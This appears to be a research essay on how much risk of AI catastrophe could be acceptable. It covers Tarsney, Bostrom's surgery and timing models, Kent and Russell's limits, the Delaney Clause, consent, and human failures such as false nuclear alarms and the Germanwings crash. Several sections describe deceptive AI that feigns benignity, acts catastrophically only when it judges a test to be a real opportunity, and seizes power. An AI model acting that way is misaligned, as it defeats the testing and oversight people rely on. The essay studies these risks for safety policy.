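Christian Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a probability threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In Tarsney's example, a person has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. Helping then dominates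 going to the game if the chance that the promise was made is at least one half. This answers the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary, but one half is very lenient. Tarsney accepts that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person, and treats the result as a minimum that other principles could make stricter.

Tarsney also argues that the marksman makes two choices even when firing one bullet, because each skier could live or die separately. If the only options were to kill both skiers or neither, the marksman would be making one choice, and the same shot would be impermissible. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

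Another approach is to ignore very small risks. Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) defends lexical priority in this way, but whether a risk counts as small depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Martin Smith imagines a huge pile of painkillers that contains ten poisoned pills. The chance of picking any particular poisoned pill may be small enough to ignore even if the chance of picking one of the ten is not. People could likewise dismiss extinction from AI by listing a hundred routes to it and finding each too unlikely to matter. Smith therefore proposes ignoring an outcome only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short, careful drive would need one, unlike picking a poisoned pill from a pile known to contain some. Yudkowsky would deny that extinction from AI needs a special explanation.

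Huemer prefers to give up absolute priorities. If the reason against an action that is sure to commit some wrong has finite weight W, then the reason against an action with probability p of committing it has weight pW, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. But people can also keep an absolute priority and accept some risk. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100 units however many people survive, and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Then no number of lives saved can justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough lives can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so. Similarly, someone could rank survival above every other good, so that no benefit would justify certain extinction, and still accept a small chance of it.

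### Never choosing catastrophe

Passengers who accept some chance of an accident would still refuse to fly with a pilot who was willing to crash on purpose on one flight in a million, even if accidents were more common than that. Many people would apply the same standard to AI. This is the easiest of the three meanings to defend, because a system can meet the standard even though accidents remain possible. It also makes sense to treat deliberate harm differently from an equally likely accident, because deliberate harm reveals something about the system's aims.

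The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains this with an imaginary AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything like building a doomsday device. Catastrophic actions are too complex for a benign system to take at random. A deceptive system, which only pretends to be benign, sometimes decides to take one, so its catastrophe rate will be much higher than a benign system's, even if both are tiny. The Center is looking for ways to estimate such rates without having to find an input that triggers catastrophic behaviour.

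Suppose a benign assistant suggests a catastrophic action once in a trillion decisions and a deceptive one does so once in 10,000. The makers of an assistant are 99% confident that it is benign, and then they see it suggest a catastrophic action. The odds that it is deceptive are now (0.01 × 10⁻⁴) to (0.99 × 10⁻¹²), or about a million to one. The makers should therefore stop using it after a single bad suggestion.

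They also could not rely on the rate they saw in testing. If testers catch a deceptive AI attempting a catastrophe once in a million trials, they may have measured only how often it mistakes a test for a real opportunity. It might attempt a catastrophe nearly every time it had a real opportunity.

A catastrophe is less likely to be an accident when causing it takes many steps. Building a doomsday device takes many correct steps, which nobody completes by chance. But a president can start a nuclear war with one order, and an AI with the same authority could do so through one honest misjudgement. Benign systems with that much authority could therefore have a substantial accident rate, so a disaster would be weaker evidence of bad aims.

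Choosing a catastrophe is also hard to define. Under the doctrine of double effect, it is wrong to harm innocent people intentionally but sometimes permissible to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Huemer considers a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender. The pilot could claim not to have intended to harm the innocent, because the plan would also have worked if everyone in the city had been a soldier. Huemer thinks supporters of the doctrine have to reject this excuse and say that the prohibition applies if the pilot has good reason to believe the victims are innocent. They would then need to decide how probable the victims' innocence has to be.

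An AI that covered the world's farmland with data centres would have a similar excuse, since nobody's death would be part of its plan. A useful rule must therefore cover any action that the AI expects to cause a catastrophe, whatever the action's purpose. Such a rule again requires a threshold, because people must decide how likely a catastrophe has to be before taking the action counts as choosing the catastrophe. The exact figure may matter less here, because an AI that decides to seize power from humanity fully expects humanity to lose control, and that expectation exceeds any plausible threshold.

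Language models raise a further difficulty because a program draws each token, or piece of text, at random. Every token normally has a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of appearing, including a plan for a catastrophe. Developers can make the program discard unlikely tokens, which reduces the chance of many texts to exactly zero. But this offers little protection against a model with bad aims, which may give a harmful plan a high probability.

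If "never" means a probability of exactly zero, a model that samples its outputs usually can't meet that standard. "Never" makes more sense as a claim that only many independent slips at once could produce the catastrophe. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, an action is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If a separate feature of the model causes each one, and each feature is independently active 1% of the time, the chance of all 20 together is (1/100)^20, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody would ever see this happen, and it would be strange to say that the model sometimes chooses catastrophe.

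However, the slips may not be independent. A model that usually refuses a request might draw "yes" as its first word and then competently carry out the whole task. This may happen with some of the mostly refused prompts that Jones and colleagues found. If a model responds to a single unlucky word by pursuing a catastrophe, it does sometimes choose one, even though chance determines when. A model that noticed the slip and stopped would be much safer, even if both models drew the unlucky word equally often.

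Developers who require that an AI never choose to cause a catastrophe will still be uncertain whether it meets that requirement. If they refuse to run it while there is any chance that it has bad aims, they are again demanding a probability of zero. They could instead reject any system they find willing to cause a catastrophe, set a separate limit on accidents, and require high confidence in the aims of the remaining systems, though they would still have to decide how much confidence is enough.

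### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause in American food law bars regulators from approving an additive once they have found that it causes cancer in humans or animals, however small the risk. Congress adopted the clause in 1958, according to DLA Piper's *FDA bans Red Dye No. 3 under the Delaney Clause* (2025). The version for colour additives dates from 1960, according to Covington's *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025). Congress did not require proof that an additive carries no risk of cancer, which no manufacturer could provide.

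The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make an exception for negligible risks. It had allowed four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) in processed food before there was evidence that they caused cancer. When it found in 1988 that they did, it continued to allow them because it considered the risk de minimis, or too small to matter. Environmental Law Reporter's *Les v. Reilly* (1992) explains that a federal appeals court ruled that the clause permitted no such exception, however small or insignificant the risk. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993, according to an EPA notice in the Federal Register (1994).

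The ruling exposed an inconsistency in the law, which allowed carcinogenic pesticides on raw food. A residue could be legal on a grape but illegal in a raisin once drying concentrated it. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted a prediction that the decision might affect dozens of other pesticides and most major fruit and vegetable crops. GAO's *Pesticides* (1994), a report by Congress's audit office, set out options for a single standard. Congress adopted a single standard in 1996 with the Food Quality Protection Act, which exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause. The EPA now had to find a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from residues in both raw and processed food.

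The old rule was unworkable because regulators could not consider the size of a risk. They had to ban a negligible risk in one food while the law allowed a similar or larger one in another. They also could not consider whether farmers would switch to something more dangerous after a ban.

The clause still applies to food and colour additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used it to ban the dye Red No. 3 from food and swallowed medicines. According to the FDA's order (Federal Register, 2025), the dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. The agency had ended the dye's use in cosmetics in 1990 because of thyroid tumours in rats. Although the clause allows no exceptions, the agency left the approval for food in place for another 35 years and revoked it only after campaigners petitioned for a ban.

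A similar rule for AI would ban any system found to choose catastrophe in testing, however rarely. Developers could comply with it, unlike a demand for zero probability, but it would have some of the Delaney Clause's faults. A model might choose catastrophe only in artificial tests, just as the dye's mechanism operates only in rats. A deceptive model that passed every test would remain legal, like a carcinogen that nobody had tested. But the EPA's case for ignoring negligible risks would be weaker for AI, because a tiny amount of a pesticide usually does little harm, while an AI that would choose catastrophe only in rare circumstances might cause one the first time those circumstances arose.

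## How much risk the benefits of superintelligence could justify

Anyone who accepts some risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe has to decide how much risk to accept and for what benefit. Published answers differ enormously. One physicist sees a respectable case for keeping the risk from an experiment far below one in 10²² per year. One philosopher's simplest model implies that launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would raise the life expectancy of people alive today even if it had a 96% chance of killing them all.

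### Limits on experiments that might end the world

Arthur Compton's figure of three in a million for the risk of the Trinity test was a limit as well as an estimate. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton. According to Buck, he would have stopped the atomic bomb project if calculations had put the chance of vaporising the earth above about three in a million, and the result was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that level equals about 7,000 expected deaths. The limit covers the whole project, so it can't be compared directly with an annual limit.

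Compton's number probably did not come from a calculation. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Adrian Kent (2003) points out that the Los Alamos study of the danger gives no probability. Hans Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. But Compton never corrected Buck's story, and Kent infers that Compton regarded a risk of this size as borderline acceptable for the sake of the wartime bomb.

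Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, was mainly concerned with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Before it started up, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the planet into exotic matter. Two groups of physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group used the evidence from stars to derive an upper bound of two in 100 million on the chance of a quick catastrophe during the collider's ten-year life, and called this bound "safe and stringent". The other group used the evidence from the Moon and eventually derived bounds that ranged up to one in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

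Kent multiplied these bounds by the world's six billion people and got 120 and 60,000 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. The leader of the European panel called the multiplication "absurd". An upper bound is not an estimate, and Kent agrees that the real risk is exactly zero if current physics is right. But he argues that a bound is reassuring by itself only if people would go ahead knowing the risk was that high.

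The group that used the Moon at first called a bound of one in 10,000 "a comfortable margin of error", but dropped the phrase after Kent's criticism. In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at the group's mistake. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been only e^(−10,000). The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe. If the collider's chance of destroying the earth were one in 10,000, however, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have survived with probability e^(−1), or 37%, so its survival is almost no evidence against a risk of that size.

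Kent derived his own limit from British policy on nuclear waste, which required the chance of an accident that might kill about five people to stay below one in a million per year, or five millionths of an expected death per year. For a catastrophe that kills six billion people, the same expected loss gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent then supposed that ten billion people could live on earth at any time for another billion years, each for 100 years. Extinction would then mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as before, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² per year. He calls this estimate crude. Nobody could use the methods of Ord and colleagues to show that a real project met either limit, because the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would be far larger than the limit itself.

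Kent's calculation leaves out benefits, and he accepts that this criticism is partly fair. A collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the probability of that is not obviously small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. He has less sympathy for the "asteroid test", which permits any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. The fact that far more people die of natural causes would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. Unlike that industry, superintelligence might also reduce deaths from natural causes.

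### Russell's comparison with nuclear meltdowns

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, derives a limit on extinction risk from the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million per year. In Damian Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. PC Gamer quotes testimony in which he put the risk that humanity would accept at about one in 100 million per year.

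This limit is only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction is worse by a much larger factor. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill eight million times as many. A limit proportional to deaths would then be about one in 80 trillion per year, which is much closer to Kent's. Russell's figure is still strict by the standards of other industries. Under US aviation guidance, any system failure likely to destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or a chance of about one in 100,000 for an aircraft flying nonstop for a year.

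Russell also told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Technology executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, as quoted in the interview, range from 10% to 25%. Such estimates usually cover the whole transition to superhuman AI. Spread evenly over 25 years, they come to between 0.4% and 1% a year, or 400,000 to a million times the limit of one in 100 million. Russell may have had something like this in mind, though he does not give his working in the interview. If the estimates are instead chances per year, they are between ten million and 250 million times Russell's limits.

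His limit does not depend on how much good a superintelligence might do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, by contrast, wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2% if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts equates a 2% risk with about 160 million expected deaths.

### Bostrom's surgery model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that preventing human extinction should be a global priority. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) nevertheless argues that people now alive could gain from very risky AI. Several writers, including Russell, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and the risks add up. The operation might kill the patient immediately,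 but success would give them many healthy years. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That chance is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

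(1 − x) × 1400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success raises life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is about 33%. It returns to 67% if life after the launch is also twice as good.

The limit depends heavily on how many people would benefit. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only billionaires lived for 1,400 years. If 10% of people received the treatment and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. If 1% received it, the limit would be 25%. Another commenter objected that the model treats death as the worst possible result, but a badly aligned AI might keep people in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a success would be good, the limit would be about 49%.

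People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, people have a yearly chance of death m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and safety work reduces the launch risk p at a constant rate λ. Waiting longer is worthwhile as long as the yearly reduction in risk, λp, exceeds m₀(1 − p) − m₁. That second quantity is roughly the yearly chance of dying before a launch that would have saved you. The two are equal, and people should launch, when

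p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

| Fall in launch risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 1 year |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10% fall lowers a 20% risk to 18%. Waits are short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work finishes soon. In every row, the acceptable risk is at least thousands of times Compton's limit of three in a million. Waiting until the risk fell to that limit would be worthwhile only if safety work halved the risk every 45 minutes.

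### Discounting, risk aversion and testing

The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the 40 years of life people now expect are worth about 18 years, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth only about 33. The limit for an immediate launch then falls to 44%, or to 72% if life after the launch is twice as good. Discounting can also lengthen the best delay. If the launch risk starts at 80% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from 14 years to 76.

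Discounting also leads the old and the young to accept different levels of risk. At a 3% discount rate, someone with ten years left would gain from a launch with a risk of up to 76%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 34%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people, and that giving priority to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

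Most people also value an extra decade more if they would otherwise die at 30 than if they would live for a thousand years. Few would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. Bostrom adds this kind of risk aversion to a version of his model with discounting and a better quality of life. If the risk starts at around 20% or higher and safety work reduces it by 10% a year, people in this version still launch once it falls to around 20%.

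His more elaborate models allow safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. He expects rapid progress for a few months, slower progress for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. This pattern favours reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment. In one scenario where the system is ready now, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk is 1%, wait about four months if it is 5%, and wait 1.3 years if it is 20%. He also models people who don't know the risk and run tests to estimate it. They start by treating seven risk levels between 1% and 99% as equally likely, and across eight scenarios the average risk when they launch is between 4% and 21%.

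A commenter on Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the main results leave little room for medicine to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does model a sudden fall in death rates before the launch. In one scenario with an initial risk of 50%, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, but he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. He replied that progress on ageing, or on cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), would be a good reason to wait longer. He added that research on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to be frozen.

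Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and he says that choosing a date all things considered would mean weighing other factors too. He also assumes in his models that someone can choose the date. In practice, he warns, a badly designed pause could move AI development to less cooperative countries or into military programmes, or could become permanent.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Besides lengthening lives, AI could speed up economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers AI that does this but carries a constant chance of extinction each year. A planner maximising everyone's welfare has to decide how long to keep using it. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends strongly on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already rich, and people should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates.

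A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance of causing extinction each year. When people stop using it, growth and danger both stop. Let c be income relative to today's, and let welfare be 6 + ln c, so that every doubling of income is equally valuable. Expected welfare after T years of AI is then

e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T).

Expected welfare is highest at T = 40, when incomes are 55 times today's and the accumulated chance of extinction is 33%. If welfare is instead 7 − 1/c, which also starts at 6 but can never exceed 7, people should stop after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4%. No amount of wealth could then justify a single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction, because success could raise welfare only from 6 to almost 7.

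The answer can also change abruptly with the risk. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, then even with the first welfare formula people should never use the AI. Lower death rates make a larger difference than money because they give people more years of life, which extinction would also take away. Extra years also lose value more slowly than extra money does. This is why Bostrom's limits are so high. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich without making them live much longer has no reason to accept limits like his.

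### People who do not exist yet

All of Bostrom's limits would be lower if future generations counted. A person who waits for safer AI has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but humanity does not die out at that rate. If the aim is for humanity to survive, delay is harmful only because something else might cause extinction in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk from AI. If b is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, humanity is most likely to survive both dangers if it launches AI when the risk from AI is b/(b + λ).

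The table applies this rule to a launch risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, with Bostrom's result in the first row for comparison.

| What a year's delay costs | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance that a given person dies | 19% | 8 months |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% chance of extinction from other causes | 0.09% | 51 years |
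| One-in-a-billion chance of extinction, from asteroids alone | About one in 100 million | 160 years |

With nothing else changed, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of about 20 million from the first row to the last. The last figure happens to match Russell's less strict one. People disagree widely about the chance of extinction from war or engineered disease, so they will disagree about which row to use. The longer waits also assume that safety work continues at the same pace for decades, which Bostrom doubts.

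Even limited concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launch. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With the launch risk in the table, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. They could still expect to live for about 1,000 years. If they gave up half of their life expectancy, they would wait about 38 years and the risk would be around 0.35%.

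Another commenter found it indefensible to ignore future people, and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's whole future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think ignoring future people is the correct moral view, only one that deserves some weight, and that his earlier papers took the opposite approach. He also thinks that governments behave more as if they served their current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. The commenter accepted that governments give future people less weight, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction, because a politician told that everyone would become infertile but otherwise live happily would still call it a catastrophe.

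### Killing 97% of people for certain

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter used this to construct a variant of Bostrom's gamble. In Bostrom's gamble, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets a very long life. In the commenter's version, 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% are certain to get the long life. If chance decides who survives, each person has the same prospects in both cases, so a model that only adds up expected years of life must rate them equally. The commenter thinks nearly everyone would find the certain killing abhorrent. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should consider Bostrom's gamble even worse, because in the commenter's version the survivors could have children.

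Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that the model ignores how the benefits are distributed. He also suggested that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected results were the same. A lottery would also leave some people dead and others with very long lives, which would trouble anyone who cares about unequal outcomes.

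His distinction between killing people and allowing progress would not much help a company that launched a system it expected to kill everyone. The commenter also pointed out that the objection applies to the later models at lower risks. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, people in the timing model would launch once the risk had fallen to 32%. Someone who would refuse to kill 32% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries needs a reason to accept a 32% chance of killing everyone for the same benefit.

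### Consent

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, complains in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, Bostrom's calculation does not describe what most people want. He also accuses Bostrom of restricting the analysis to existing people so that he can disown its conclusions if anyone objects.

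In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the paper puts a social planner in charge of the patient's operation. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the tradeoffs can inform that decision whoever makes it. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open whether a company may act on the result without asking anyone.

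Scientists have rarely asked the public whether to take such risks. According to AI Impacts, the public did not learn until many years after the Trinity nuclear test that scientists had worried about igniting the atmosphere. In 2007 a committee of astronomers drafted a principle that a body broadly representative of humanity should decide whether to send messages to extraterrestrials, but the field never adopted it. The public now knows more about the estimated risks of AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that September when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post viewed more than 110 million times.

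The kind of vote Häggström wants would still expose some people to a risk they had rejected. If older voters followed their own interests in Bostrom's discounted model, they could approve a 50% risk that would not be worth taking for anyone with 60 years left. Children would have no vote, although they would have the most years to lose.

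## How human officials fail and how institutions survive it

People have lived for decades with the risk that a president, a launch officer or an airline pilot would cause a disaster, though nobody held a vote on it. Those who treat this as a precedent for AI rely on the factual claims that people in such posts do fail and that institutions usually stop a failure before it becomes a catastrophe.

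### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. Data from a software test had leaked into the live warning system. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that about 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. He was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems were reporting no launches.

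Kimball (2019) dates Brzezinski's call to 3 June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip was replacing zeros with twos in messages that normally reported 000 missiles. A count of 2,200 fits that fault well. The chip caused another false alert three days later. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when NORAD called senior officers into a conference to assess a possible attack. The test data caused one and the chip caused two. In the other two, a falling rocket body looked like a submarine's missile on radar, and a missile from a Soviet training exercise seemed to be heading for the United States.

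On 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that satellites had detected several missile launches from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains that five missiles seemed too few for a real attack and that ground radar showed nothing. A satellite had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

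Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the common claim that Petrov saved the world is an exaggeration. The alarm had apparently gone automatically to the General Staff, whose officers would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov's help. If they had believed it, they would at most have issued a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted but does not launch anything. Soviet leaders planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Chatham House gives Petrov slightly more credit, for calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. Petrov could not know what others would do, and Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), praises his courage in contradicting the computer.

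In most of these cases machines failed and people corrected them, but people caused false alarms too. In January 1978, Podvig writes, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official without telling headquarters. Higher command centres received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, and an army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

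### Six nuclear weapons that nobody noticed

In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving unarmed cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) describes how staff at Minot changed which missiles would go but did not update the documents the crews worked from. As a result, six missiles on the crews' list still carried nuclear warheads. The crew that opened the storage building did not check them properly. The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked them again, but none did.

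The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under the right wing, which were unarmed, according to DVIDS's *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*. After the flight, the weapons sat unnoticed at Barksdale for another nine hours until a ground crew followed the procedure and found the warheads, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

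The checks had been weakening for years. To save time, crews hitched up the trailer before colleagues had finished the first inspection, which should have taken 45 minutes. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a check of serial numbers each time a bomber's weapons changed hands.

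### Pilots who crash on purpose

No one at NORAD or Minot wanted to hurt anyone, but on 24 March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The official French report, *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (BEA, 2016), found that he waited until the captain had left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100, and kept the door locked for the last ten minutes. People outside struck the door violently but could not break it, because manufacturers had strengthened cockpit doors to keep intruders out. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment, but neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities.

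Pilots very rarely crash commercial flights on purpose. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) cites a count of eight pilot suicides, some of them ambiguous, among roughly a billion commercial flights in 50 years, or about one in 125 million. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 290 million to one in 63 million. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi, Friedman and colleagues, 2016) searched more widely and, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, found 65 suicides and 13 murder-suicides by pilots in the 60 years to April 2015.

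Most pilots who kill themselves by crashing a plane are alone. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, counted eight suicides among 2,758 fatal accidents between 2003 and 2012, and the pilot was the only person on board in seven of them. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* gives a similar share for 1993 to 2012, 24 of 7,244 fatal accidents. Deliberate crashes account for a much larger share of deaths on airliners, because accidents have become so rare. Between 2011 and 2020, they were the second most common cause of death in crashes of Western-built airliners.

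As alyssavance points out, intentional murder is more like misaligned aims in an AI than like an error. Errors and intentional harm require different precautions. A colleague checking someone's work can catch an honest mistake because the person who made it usually wants to know about it. Someone who intends harm can wait until the colleague has left, as the co-pilot did.

### How low the human rate might be

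Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. By the rule of three, the annual chance of nuclear war is below 3/80, or almost 4%, with 95% confidence. If the true chance were close to that limit, a nuclear war within the next 80 years would be about 95% likely.

| Chance of nuclear war per year | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 3.75% | 5% |
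| 10% | 0.02% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is one in 10,000 as if it is one in 100, so the record does little to show which rate is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same and independent every year, although 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was surely more dangerous than most. And because a war that killed everyone would leave nobody to count the years, the record might look good even if people had only been lucky.

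There is even less evidence about presidents. Fourteen people have held the office since the United States first had nuclear weapons, and none has launched them by mistake. Solving (1 − p)^14 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit of about 19% on the chance that a given president would. Even this limit assumes that each of them faced a real test, but nobody asked Carter to make a launch decision during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The closest thing to a test may be Boris Yeltsin's statement that he used his nuclear suitcase in January 1995, after a Norwegian research rocket set off a Russian alarm. Podvig doubts this too, and cites evidence that someone demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the following day. Decades of false alarms have therefore tested the people and machines that filter warnings, but have hardly tested presidents' judgement.

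Leaders have a much worse record if deliberate decisions count. Truman meant to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the bombs killed more than 100,000 people. Hitler, Stalin and Mao each caused many millions of deaths through murder, war or famine. Rulers therefore caused at least three catastrophes in one century, though humanity recovered from all of them.

Estimates per decision give much lower rates. US drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Assuming 100 decisions per mile, alyssavance calculates that about one decision in ten billion is fatal. A commenter objected that few of those decisions could kill someone, and that a driver can correct most mistakes with the next decision. If only one decision in 1,000 could be fatal, the rate per relevant decision would be one in ten million. Other commenters credited the low rate partly to the engineers who design roads and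 cars. One had read that pilots make an error about every six minutes. Yet before the pandemic only a handful of the 40 million commercial flights each year ended in a fatal crash, so nearly all of those errors must have been harmless or corrected in time.

### How institutions contain one person's failure

Most people in dangerous jobs can do only limited harm. A pilot can kill the people on one aircraft and some on the ground, which is far short of a catastrophe. People who want to do more harm usually need help. To launch an American land-based missile, two officers in an underground control centre have to turn their keys together, and normally a second centre has to send the command as well, so one rogue officer cannot start a war this way.

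This arrangement restrains crews much more than it restrains a president. The same officers train to carry out a valid order within minutes, without judging whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. Dictators have also made people cooperate by killing or frightening those who might have refused.

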